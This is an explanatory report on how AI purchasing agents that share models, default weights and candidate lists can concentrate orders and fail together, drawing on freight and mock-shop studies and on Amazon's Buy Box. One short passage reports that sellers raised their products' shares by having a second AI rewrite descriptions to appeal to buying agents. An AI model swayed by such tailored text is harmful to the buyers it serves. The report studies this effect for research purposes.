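# Correlated failure among AI purchasing agents that share objectives and suppliers

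## How AI purchasing agents choose suppliers

An AI purchasing agent is software that compares suppliers or products and then either places an order for a buyer or makes a choice that the buyer only has to confirm. The buyer may be a household ordering toothpaste or a manufacturer hiring a truck. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents more broadly, as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to pursue the goals of a principal, the person or firm that deploys it. They expect business procurement to be among the early markets for such agents, because evaluating suppliers well takes people a lot of effort.

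Most of these agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text that take instructions and respond in ordinary language. A handful of companies supply the models. Buyers also tend to look at the same few facts about a supplier: price, delivery speed and ratings from earlier customers. Buyers who have never heard of one another can therefore choose the same supplier, and if that supplier fails or its rating was wrong, they all lose at the same time.

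### One order, from request to delivery

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do the buying. They logged every prompt and reply, so a reader can follow a single order from start to finish.

A shipper (a company with goods to move) has one load for the day, weighing between 5 and 30 tons, and a standing priority such as low cost or high reliability. The platform shows the shipper's agent a candidate list of suppliers, which contains three to twenty of the market's twenty carriers. Each carrier has one line of text giving its quoted price, customer rating, daily capacity in tons and route specialty score. The prompt also summarises the shipper's last five shipments and flags any that failed. The model then returns three carriers in order of preference.

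The platform offers the load to three carriers in turn, moving to the next only if the previous one is full. If all three are full, the load stays where it is and the shipper bears the cost of the delay. The freight trade calls this waterfall tendering.

Buyers of goods usually also consider lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. *Flowr* (2026) describes an ordering agent for supermarket chains that weighs lead times, minimum order quantities, past prices and current stock. The agent chooses among alternative suppliers based on quality history, delivery reliability and price, and drafts a purchase order for a person to approve.

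A consumer purchase has fewer steps. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a mock online shop. The agent opens a results page with eight products, takes a screenshot, reads the prices, ratings and review counts from it, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. The default prompt gives no requirements and tells the model to judge "what would work well for a typical person". Real requests often give little more detail. Shahidi and colleagues write that an agent may miss what its principal wants because people cannot fully state their preferences, or because the agent misreads what they did state. They expect better models to reduce the misreading but still leave many preferences unstated. A model is likely to fill in a missing preference the same way for every buyer who leaves it out.

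An agent can choose only from the suppliers on its candidate list, so it matters who draws up that list. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne relays a distinction between agents that a shopping platform provides to its visitors and agents that buyers bring themselves. A platform's own agent may never show a competitor's product. Platforms can also block outside agents, as Amazon has done with Meta's Muse agent on its retail site, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

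### Fixed scores and rankings in words

Companies scored their suppliers long before language models existed. *Ex Ante Estimation of Payable Relief and Compensation Timing for Supplier Selection* (2026) traces the research back to a survey by Dickson, who found that quality, delivery, performance history, price and several other attributes all influenced the choice. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. For supplier $j$, with quality rating $q_j$, quoted price $p_j$ and quoted lead time $l_j$, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

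$$S_j = w_q q_j - w_p p_j - w_l l_j$$

where the buyer sets the weights $w$. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for quality, 0.5 for price and 0.2 for lead time. A good but rather expensive supplier (quality 0.9, price 0.4, lead time 0.5) scores −0.03. A cheaper, weaker one (quality 0.6, price 0.3, lead time 0.5) scores −0.07, so the first gets the order. A buyer who cares much more about price, with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, would pick the second. Two buyers with the same weights and the same data will agree every time. Ezaki and colleagues included a rule of this kind in their market, identical for all shippers, as a yardstick for the language models.

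A language model gets the same attributes as text and has no written weights. Its answer can also change from one run to the next, because developers usually let some randomness into the way a model composes its reply. Researchers can still estimate what weights its choices imply. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 scenarios for each product category, in which they shuffled the products' positions on the page and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews at random. They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice, in which the probability of picking product $j$ is

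$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

and $U_j$ is a weighted sum of the product's attributes. All three models they tested (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) reacted to price and ratings in the direction one would expect, though with very different strength. All three also gave weight to where a product stood on the page, which hardly any buyer would put in a score on purpose. They made plain mistakes too. When the products were identical and one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one about 9% of the time. These are models from 2025, and the error rates fell with newer releases, so the particular numbers have probably dated.

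For most purposes, one can treat a language model's choice of supplier as based on a weighted score, with weights that nobody chose and some added noise.

### Price, lead time and ratings as stand-ins

Under either method, the agent optimises a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the buyer wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare fully specifying what the buyer wants to writing a contract that covers every eventuality, which is generally impossible.

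Purchasing agents can choose the wrong supplier when they use quoted price as a proxy for total cost. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) contains a purchasing test in which the right answer is the supplier with the lowest landed cost (quantity times unit price, plus a fixed shipping charge) among those that can deliver in time. For example, using figures within the test's ranges, one supplier might charge 20 each for five units plus 80 for shipping, a total of 180, while another charges 30 each plus 10 for shipping, a total of 160. An agent that sorts by unit price would choose the first supplier and pay 20 more.

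A supplier's quoted lead time can differ from its actual delivery time. The same test mixes outdated quotes with current ones, and the outdated quotes show shorter lead times. An agent that uses an old quote of four days from a supplier that now needs twelve will receive the goods eight days later than planned. Even a current quote is a forecast, made before the supplier knows how many other orders are about to come in.

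A rating summarises past customers' experience, and the buyer needs to know about the next delivery. In the freight simulation, one newcomer had a true reliability of 0.90, about as high as the market allowed, but four unlucky early reviews left it with a displayed rating of 0.25. By the end of the month it had carried 81 loads and its rating had reached 0.84. An agent that went by ratings on the first day would have passed over one of the best carriers available. (Reliability in this simulation affects only the reviews and never whether a load arrives, so the example shows how far off a rating can be and says nothing about the cost.)

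Some of these errors are peculiar to one buyer and some are the same for everybody. If $v_j$ is what supplier $j$ is really worth to a typical buyer, the score that buyer $i$'s agent gives it is

$$s_{ij} = v_j + c_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $c_j$ is the common error, the part of the mistake that all buyers share, and $e_{ij}$ is buyer-specific noise, which comes from different needs, different data or randomness. For example, an unlucky rating on a public platform is part of $c_j$, while one company's out-of-date copy of a price list is part of $e_{ij}$. Economists care about this distinction because, as Hadfield and Koh explain, mistakes by AI buyers don't distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Buyer-specific noise can average out in this way, but a common error can't, however many buyers there are.

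### Monoculture, concentration and correlated failure

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar algorithms, models or data. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can be worse off as a group when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative each firm had, because they then make the same errors.

Two measures of concentration are commonly used to describe where buyers' orders go, as distinct from monoculture, which describes how buyers decide. The top-three share is the share of orders going to the three most chosen suppliers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares, and runs from near 0, when orders are spread over very many suppliers, to 1, when one supplier gets every order. Ten suppliers with equal shares give an HHI of 0.10 and a top-three share of 30%. If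 four suppliers split the orders 70, 10, 10 and 10, the HHI is 0.52 and the top-three share is 90%. A split of 30, 30, 30 and 10 has the same top-three share but an HHI of only 0.28, so the HHI better shows how much buyers depend on a single supplier. Ezaki and colleagues compute their top-three share from a running record of first choices. Each day's choices count 5% less than the next day's, giving the record an effective memory of about twenty days.

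Correlated failure means that a shared cause makes losses hit many buyers at once more often than independent failures would. Suppose two buyers each face a 5% chance that a delivery fails. If they use unrelated suppliers, both deliveries fail once in 400 times. If they share a supplier whose breakdowns stop all its deliveries, both fail once in 20 times. Each buyer's own risk is 5% in both cases, so a buyer that looks only at its own orders may see nothing wrong.

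In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a carrier breaks down and its customers rush to a second carrier, which is overwhelmed and fails to deliver to its regular customers too. Stopping a cascade early protects everyone further along. If fifty buyers depend on one factory and it burns down, the fire affects them all directly, so there is no chain of failures between them to stop. Concentrated orders can lead to either kind of failure, and one event can include both.

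### How far such agents are in use in late 2026

In late 2026, AI mostly advises buyers, who place the order themselves. At some large companies, it also negotiates terms with suppliers. Autonomous ordering, where the agent spends the buyer's money without a person checking the purchase, is still rare among consumers, and most companies tightly limit it. Published figures often combine these uses. Advice can also concentrate demand if enough people follow it.

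The most quoted consumer figures are about advice. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that visits to American retail sites from AI services, counted when people clicked on a link, rose 91% from a year earlier. Adobe did not disclose what share of all visits came this way, and it sells a product for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, as Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) pointed out. Adobe also reported that these visitors completed a purchase 72% more often than others, but the analytics firm Quantum Metric, as cited in etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), found that 3.01% of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase in the five days before Cyber Monday, against 3.82% of all retail visits. Quantum Metric also found that automated shopping agents placed far fewer orders than people did.

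One in five shoppers now starts a search in an AI tool, but only about 8% have ever had an agent buy something for them, according to Salesforce figures reported in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers, so it has an incentive to exaggerate the trend.

Companies are releasing these products cautiously. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its agents pay in online shops, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Every purchase requires the user's approval and a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) reported that the company expects users to be able to approve purchases in advance later, within a spending cap or a time limit. OpenAI released an earlier feature,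 Instant Checkout, in autumn 2025 but quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Digiday reported that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at 50, 100 or 200 dollars. It also reported a survey by Okta, a company that sells identity-checking software, in which 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review.

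Few AI agents place orders, and one may account for most of those orders. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, attributed 53% of AI agent orders to Meta's Muse, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because it is one vendor's count over one holiday season.

Estimates of AI use in business procurement depend heavily on the question asked. According to CNews' *B2B-Center* (2026), the research and advisory firm Gartner estimates that 17% of organisations use AI agents in procurement and that another 60% plan to within two years. *The Future Of Procurement* (2026), by the consultancy AlixPartners, reports that about 5% of organisations have AI "fully deployed" across procurement and that 60% are planning or piloting it. Both firms sell advice on such projects.

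B2B-Center, a Russian trading platform that offers its own AI agents, found that 61% of the Russian companies it surveyed use AI in purchasing in some form, but only 13% use it to search for suppliers, 9% to analyse the data in suppliers' bids and 4% to process orders and invoices. In another Russian survey, more than 75% of companies were not considering handing AI the whole purchasing cycle, according to CNews' *Бизнес использует ИИ в закупках, но не готов доверить ему выбор поставщиков* (2026). In March and April 2026, Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives at larger firms in North America, Western Europe and Asia/Pacific, as reported by Gibson (2026) in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*. Only 18% of their organisations had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve, according to MH&L's *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain*.

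Negotiation is further along at a few companies. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate binding terms with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 laboratory negotiations. They took about three rounds, where theory predicted little more than one, and the delay reduced the possible gains by 21% to 34%. An agent that negotiates with a supplier the buyer has already chosen affects the terms of the order but does little to concentrate demand.

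Businesses let AI agents order on their own only within limits. Amazon's cloud division now offers agents that search for, assess and buy business software on AWS Marketplace, and each customer sets a budget, the permitted product categories and rules for when a purchase goes to a person, according to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*. An executive at the security firm Vanta expects agents to handle small, frequent purchases on their own while people keep approving major deals. In freight, the first commercial agents that find carriers automatically were announced only in 2026. None of these sources includes a count of orders that agents placed without anyone's approval, so the share of business spending that agents already control is unknown.

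## Why a shared score sends many buyers to the same supplier

Unconnected buyers send more of their orders to the same supplier when the top-scoring supplier's lead is large compared with how much scores differ from buyer to buyer.

### From scores to shares of orders

Agent $i$'s score for supplier $j$ is $s_{ij} = v_j + c_j + e_{ij}$, where $v_j$ is the supplier's real worth, $c_j$ is the error common to all agents, and $e_{ij}$ is noise specific to each buyer. Real worth is the weighted sum of price, lead time and quality, computed with the right weights and accurate data. Each agent picks the supplier with the highest score. Since $v_j + c_j$ is the same for every agent, only the noise can make two of them choose differently.

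Economists call this a random utility model, because part of each buyer's valuation is systematic and part is random. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses it as a starting point for studying how language models buy things. Calculating market shares from the model requires an assumption about the noise, usually that every $e_{ij}$ is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x/t})$. Here $t$ sets the size of the noise, whose standard deviation is about $1.28t$. We assume for now that the common error is zero.

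Suppose supplier $j$'s noise for some buyer is $x$. Then $j$ beats supplier $k$ if $k$'s noise is below $v_j - v_k + x$. Multiplying these chances over all the rivals, averaging over $x$ and substituting $u = e^{-x/t}$ gives $j$'s share of orders, $s_j$:

$$s_j = \int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-u\sum_k e^{(v_k-v_j)/t}\Big)\,du = \frac{e^{v_j/t}}{\sum_k e^{v_k/t}}$$

This is the logit formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted to the choices of shopping agents, except that $t$ now appears separately. If the common error isn't zero, $v_j + c_j$ replaces $v_j$. Orders therefore go to whichever supplier has the highest shared score, whether it earned that score or got it by mistake.

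For any two suppliers, the ratio of their shares is $e^{(v_1 - v_2)/t}$, so what matters is the gap between them divided by the noise. Take five suppliers with scores of 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.64:

| Noise $t$ | Leader's share | Second supplier's share | Top-three share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 29% | 23% | 71% | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 38% | 26% | 81% | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 25% | 93% | 0.39 |
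| 0.02 | 86% | 12% | more than 99% | 0.76 |

The leader is ahead by 0.04 in every row. Its share triples from the top row to the bottom row only because the noise is ten times smaller.

The HHI in the last column is also the chance that two randomly chosen buyers use the same supplier. Each picks supplier $j$ with probability $s_j$, so both pick $j$ with probability $s_j^2$, and summing over all suppliers gives the HHI. This chance is about one in five when $t$ is 0.20 and about three in four when $t$ is 0.02.

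This calculation assumes that each buyer's noise is independent. Suppose instead that all buyers rely on one service, which picks a supplier at random each morning using the odds in the top row and gives every buyer the same answer. Over a year the leader gets 29% of the orders and the HHI is 0.22, which looks healthy. But on any one day, every buyer depends on the same supplier. Concentration should therefore be measured over a period about as long as a supplier's failure would last.

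Software may buy with less noise than people do. People add noise when they stick with suppliers out of habit or stop reading halfway through a catalogue. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make market research and price checks much cheaper, which would remove some of that noise. Reusens and colleagues add that language models tend to reproduce the average pattern in their training data, and that the leading models have similar designs and share much of that data. Their paper is theoretical, though, and they call the evidence so far early. Nobody has measured $t$ for a real market before and after its buyers switched to agents.

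### What removing each source of sameness would do

Buyers' agents can be similar in what they optimise, the data they use, the model they run on and the suppliers they can see. These similarities overlap in practice but need different remedies.

Take again the two suppliers with equal lead times, one with quality 0.9 and price 0.4, the other with quality 0.6 and price 0.3. If lead time has a weight of 0.2 and the weights add up to 1, the better, more expensive supplier wins whenever the weight on quality is above 0.2. Buyers that share default weights all choose the same supplier, so the HHI is 1. If they instead set their own weights, spread evenly over the possible range, 75% would choose the better supplier and 25% the cheaper one, and the HHI would fall to about 0.63. But a supplier that is the cheapest, the fastest and the best rated wins under any sensible weights.

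An agent could ignore public ratings and judge suppliers on its own buyer's past deliveries. This replaces an error that all buyers share with errors specific to each buyer, but it may not spread orders much. If a supplier delivers on time 90% of the time, the on-time rate in a record of twenty deliveries will typically be off by about 0.07. With a weight of 0.3 on quality, that moves the score by only 0.02. If this were the only noise in the five-supplier example, the top-scoring supplier would still get about nine orders in ten. Most buyers also have no record for most suppliers, and suppliers would still quote everyone the same prices and lead times.

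When a purchasing agent applies a written formula, replacing its language model should change its choice of supplier very little. When the buyer lets the model decide how much each criterion counts, a different model may weigh the same facts differently. Reusens and colleagues cite studies in which different models made different choices, and others in which giving a model a specific user's profile made its choices more varied. Spreading buyers across several models also keeps an update to one model from making them all switch suppliers on the same day. How much using several models helps depends on how often the models would have agreed anyway. Developers could also make each model's choices more random, which would spread orders but give some buyers a worse supplier for no reason.

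Giving agents different candidate lists spreads their purchases across more suppliers. With no noise, every agent that sees all five suppliers picks the leader. If each agent instead sees a random three of the five, the leader appears on 60% of the lists and wins all of those. The second supplier wins 30% and the third wins 10%, for an HHI of 0.46 instead of 1. The average score of the chosen supplier falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. If a platform shows every agent the same three suppliers, it removes the other two from the market and every agent still picks the same supplier.

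Changing one of these may have no effect if the others stay the same. Ten models with ten different sets of weights will still choose the same supplier if the search page shows them only one.

### When concentration is good for buyers

If one supplier really is better, and it has the capacity to serve everyone, it should get most of the orders. Suppose the noise in the example consists entirely of mistakes, such as misread prices. Lowering $t$ from 0.20 to 0.02 then raises the value of the average buyer's supplier from 0.74 to 0.79. Orders become more concentrated because more buyers make the right choice, and reintroducing the mistakes to spread out the orders would leave the average buyer worse off.

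Now suppose the noise consists entirely of real differences between buyers. One needs delivery on Sundays, another has a warehouse next door to the fourth-ranked supplier, and so on. With $t$ at 0.20, forcing everyone to use the leader would cost the average buyer

$$t \ln \sum_k e^{(v_k - v_1)/t} \approx 0.25$$

compared with letting each buyer choose freely. That is more than the 0.16 gap between the best and worst suppliers' shared scores. When needs differ this much, agents that know their buyers' needs will spread orders across suppliers without anyone telling them to.

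The market shares are identical in the two cases, so we can't tell from shares alone whether spread-out demand is wasteful. Nor can we tell whether buyers benefit when a move to AI agents concentrates orders. Buyers gain if the agents avoid mistakes that people used to make. If the agents instead fill in unstated needs with the same default for everybody, the noise also shrinks, but buyers lose something they wanted.

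Even in the good case, the score $v_j$ doesn't account for how many other buyers depend on the same supplier, because each agent compares suppliers as if its own order were the only one. If the leader can handle only 40% of the orders, it can't serve all of the 86% of buyers that choose it.

### Amazon's Featured Offer

Amazon has used an automated rule to choose sellers for its shoppers for many years. When several sellers offer the same item, Amazon lists them all under one product page. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *How Amazon Buy Box Grows the Behemoths Market Share*, an algorithm picks one of these offers as the Featured Offer. Amazon displays it in the Buy Box, a panel with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. Shoppers who want a different seller have to open a separate list.

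This rule shows what happens when one score determines the seller for a very large number of people. However, it belongs to the platform and isn't an AI purchasing agent. It also chooses between sellers of an identical product, so buyers' needs differ less than they would if it chose between different products.

According to Gleason, Zhang and Wilson (2026), in *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon*, Amazon says its choice of seller depends on price, shipping, customer service, availability and return options. Amazon doesn't publish the weights, so researchers have had to infer them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson followed 1,000 best-selling products for six weeks in 2015 and trained a program to predict which seller would win. Two measures of price accounted for 69% of the program's predictive power.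 The program was right 75% to 85% of the time even for products with many sellers, while always guessing the cheapest seller was right only 50% to 60% of the time.

*Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search* (Lee and Musolff, 2023) uses better data, from a company that sets prices for Amazon sellers. The data cover prices, recommendations and some sales for about 50,000 products between August 2018 and March 2020. The paper estimates that taking one more day to dispatch hurts a seller's chances as much as a 4.6% higher price, while having Amazon store and ship the goods helps as much as a price cut of about 10.5%. Chen and colleagues had found that Amazon's shipping hardly mattered, perhaps because they browsed without a Prime membership, which includes free fast delivery.

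#### How many purchases follow the rule

Nearly 98% of Amazon purchases are made with the Buy Box buttons, according to the FTC's complaint, as reported in GeekWire's *FTC vs Amazon filing reveals more claims about Jeff Bezos alleged role*. This figure overstates the rule's influence because it includes purchases of products with only one seller. In Lee and Musolff's data, which contain more products with competing sellers than usual, just under 50% of sales went to the seller in the Buy Box at the time. That share also overstates the rule's influence, because many shoppers would have picked the same offer if they had compared them all.

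To isolate the influence, Lee and Musolff looked at how a seller's sales changed as it moved in and out of the Buy Box over periods of fifteen minutes. Their model divides shoppers into two groups. In simplified form, seller $j$'s share is

$$s_j = \rho\, d_j + (1-\rho)\, r_j\, b_j$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of shoppers who compare all offers, $d_j$ is the share of those shoppers who buy from $j$, $r_j$ is the chance that Amazon features $j$, and $b_j$ is the chance that a shopper who considers only $j$'s offer buys it. They estimate $\rho$ at 66%. The remaining 34% of shoppers either buy the featured offer or don't buy the product on Amazon at all, so for them the candidate list has one entry.

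#### How sharply it responds to price

Lee and Musolff estimate that a seller that raises its price by 1% reduces its chance of being featured in the Buy Box by about 20%. The seller would lose about 11% of its sales, compared with about 8% if its place in the Buy Box stayed the same.

Lee and Musolff's estimates also imply a value for the noise $t$. In their model of how Amazon chooses among sellers, the coefficient on price (as a fraction of the manufacturer's suggested price) is about −24, so $t$ is about 1/24, or 4% of the suggested price. If two sellers are otherwise equal and one is cheaper by 5% of the suggested price, the cheaper one should be featured about 77% of the time. Lee and Musolff also write that offers more than 5% above the cheapest get almost no recommendations. The coefficient doesn't support a claim that strong for two sellers, although the more expensive offer's chances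 shrink as more rivals join.

Amazon also rotates the Buy Box between sellers even when their offers haven't changed. Chen and colleagues found that the same seller held it for the full six weeks of their data for only 31% of products. Rotation spreads sales across sellers over a day or week. But Lee and Musolff treat the recommendation at any moment as the same for every shopper. If so, everyone who buys at that moment and considers only the featured offer buys from the same seller.

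Shoppers seem to benefit from the recommendations on balance. Holding prices and the number of sellers fixed, Lee and Musolff estimate that being steered towards better offers is worth $30 billion to consumers. Their long-run simulations have 4.4 fewer sellers per product, mostly ones with high costs. Both figures come from a model that doesn't include any benefit from having spare suppliers when one fails.

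#### When Amazon features nobody

Amazon sometimes removes the Buy Box from a product page. Gleason and colleagues tracked 17,754 products every hour for eight weeks in 2024, chosen because their prices or featured sellers changed often. The Buy Box was missing in 6.4% of their observations, compared with 1.5% in a broader sample. Half of the removals lasted six hours or less. After a removal, products immediately fell sharply in search results, their adverts disappeared within 12 hours, and their sales ranks were 12% worse after 48 hours. One automated decision therefore affected every seller of the product at once, including sellers that had changed nothing.

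The FTC and 17 states, which sued Amazon in 2023 for illegally maintaining a monopoly, argue that it removes the Buy Box to punish sellers who charge less on other sites. Amazon says it is protecting customers from bad prices. Gleason and colleagues found that lower prices elsewhere made a removal only modestly more likely, and that the main triggers were the featured seller leaving or raising its price. They caution that their data begin six months after the lawsuit, and Amazon may have changed its behaviour by then.

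The FTC's case was reportedly ongoing in April 2026. California has a separate case, and ILSR (2026), an advocacy group critical of Amazon, has highlighted evidence unsealed in that case.

In December 2022 the EU made promises by Amazon legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022). Amazon must treat all sellers equally when it ranks their offers. It must also show a second offer, with the same information and buying options, whenever another seller's offer differs enough in price or delivery. The second-offer requirement lasts seven years and doesn't cover Italy, where the national regulator had already imposed its own remedies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Amazon reach agreement to close two investigations*. Shoppers who never open the full list then see two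 offers instead of one. This spreads orders most when the two offers suit different people, for example when one is cheaper and the other arrives sooner.

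## How similar the choices and errors of different AI models are

Two agents that run on the same model and get the same prompt give products nearly the same scores, apart from some randomness. Agents that run on models from different companies may score products differently. In tests, these models often buy different products when the request is vague, but they seem to agree much more when the buyer states a priority and one supplier is clearly the best on it. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

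### What three models bought in a mock shop

The most detailed evidence on shopping comes from ACES, a mock shop in which Allouah and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They stocked it with eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories: fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. To measure market shares, they shuffled the products' positions on the page between trials and counted how often each model chose each product.

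A model that chose at random would give each product 12.5% of its orders. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time. Two buyers who both use Claude would both get that watch about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45), compared with 11% for a Claude user and a GPT-4.1 user. Among staplers, a few products received most of the orders, and the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers received none. Allouah and colleagues didn't run the same test on people, so we can't tell from these shares whether agents concentrate demand more than human shoppers do.

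In the separate trials behind the choice model described earlier, they also added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random products. Because price enters that model as a logarithm, dividing any other weight by the weight on price shows how large a price increase would cancel out an advantage:

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
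| "Overall Pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Claude would buy a product with the "Overall Pick" tag as often as the same product without it, even if the tagged one cost 92% more. The tag makes all three models more likely to choose a product, so a shop that tags the wrong one could cause the same error across companies.

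The models differed more in which positions on the page they tended to choose from. The fitted weights imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. Claude would most often choose the second in the top row (27%), and Gemini the third (20%). Buyers who use the same model share this kind of error, but it partly averages out if buyers use several models. Shuffling the positions hides some of the agreement between copies of one model, because on a real page that shows everyone the same order, the position bias would push all the model's users towards the same product.

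Shares also changed when a company updated its model. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, orders shifted substantially between products, although the products were the same. The model also went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Sellers can change shares too. When Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying model, the product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one iPhone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

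These are all 2025 models. A later poster by Allouah and colleagues features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again reports that choices vary by model and that orders might concentrate on a few sellers, but it gives no shares. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much a sentence such as a "best-seller" claim is worth to a seller, by raising the product's price until the agent picks it only half the time. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) cites a study by Wadi and Ma of how eight models shop when the instructions or the cost of gathering information change.

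Newer models may also be more consistent. Reusens and colleagues cite an experiment in which models faced everyday trade-offs, such as whether to wait longer in return for a discount. The larger, newer models had sharper and more stable preferences than the smaller, older ones. This corresponds to a smaller $t$, so copies of a newer model should agree with each other more often.

Models from different companies also differ in the brands they recommend. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) put 215 commercial questions to ChatGPT and Claude and found that the brands they recommended overlapped by about one-third. This is the Jaccard index, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either list. At that level of overlap, two lists of five brands would have two or three names in common.

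Coding agents, which write software on request, also choose suppliers when they decide which outside services a program will use. There is little good data on their defaults. Amplifying's *For Investors* reports 240 test decisions about how a program should handle logins. The agent wrote its own login system in 82.5% of them, chose the well-known login service Auth0 in 0.4%, and never chose Auth0's competitor Clerk. These results come from Amplifying's own tests, not records of what companies use, and Amplifying sells this kind of data to investors. If the pattern holds, the agents' shared default is to write the login system themselves rather than buy one, so many programs could fail together only if the agents wrote the same flaw into each one.

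### Why a table of prices and ratings makes models agree

Models with different weights can agree or disagree depending on what is on offer. In the freight simulation, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favoured the same carrier when given a table of prices and ratings. In ACES, models from the same three companies chose the same products at quite different rates.

Suppose two products have equally good positions on the page, and product A has a rating 0.3 higher than B but costs two and a half times as much. With the weights from ACES, GPT-4.1 would choose A 73% of the time, Claude 50% and Gemini 40%. A GPT-4.1 agent and a Gemini agent would make the same choice only 46% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected if both chose at random. If A had the same higher rating but were 20% cheaper than B, the three models would choose it 95%, 86% and 89% of the time, and the GPT-4.1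 and Gemini agents would agree 85% of the time. The weights are the same in both cases, but agreement is higher in the second because A is better on both rating and price.

The instructions also differed. Shippers in the freight market had a stated priority, such as low cost, while the ACES prompt left the model to guess what a typical person would want. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and prioritise price, price affected their choices much more and the "Overall Pick" tag affected them less. Telling them only to ignore position hardly helped.

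A plain table also removes some sources of disagreement between models, such as page layout. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a text list, Claude and GPT-4.1 both favoured the first item, although they had favoured different columns on the page. Gemini favoured the third item. The list therefore made two of the three models more alike, which would give the supplier listed first an undeserved advantage with both.

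Models also agree when there is one right answer and it is easy to see. The newest models in ACES made almost no mistakes when the prompt named a budget, a colour or a brand. They did worse when they had to notice a small difference without being told to look for it. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it about 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Both made substantially fewer of these errors when the difference in ratings was larger.

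This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it directly. A direct test would give the same models both kinds of page and change one feature at a time. If the explanation is right, agents that buy for companies will probably agree more than ACES suggests, because companies tend to state their criteria and compare suppliers on a few numbers.

### Wrong answers that models share

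Researchers know more about the mistakes models share on tests than about those they share when buying. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions both got wrong.

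When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM. Picking at random among the wrong answers would give about 13% and 33%. Part of that gap reflects how people wrote the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For example, people and models that get the capital of Australia wrong will mostly say Sydney.

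Kim and colleagues also looked at which models had the most similar errors. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. By their estimates, two models of average accuracy gave the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this difference, because two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake when the key is wrong.

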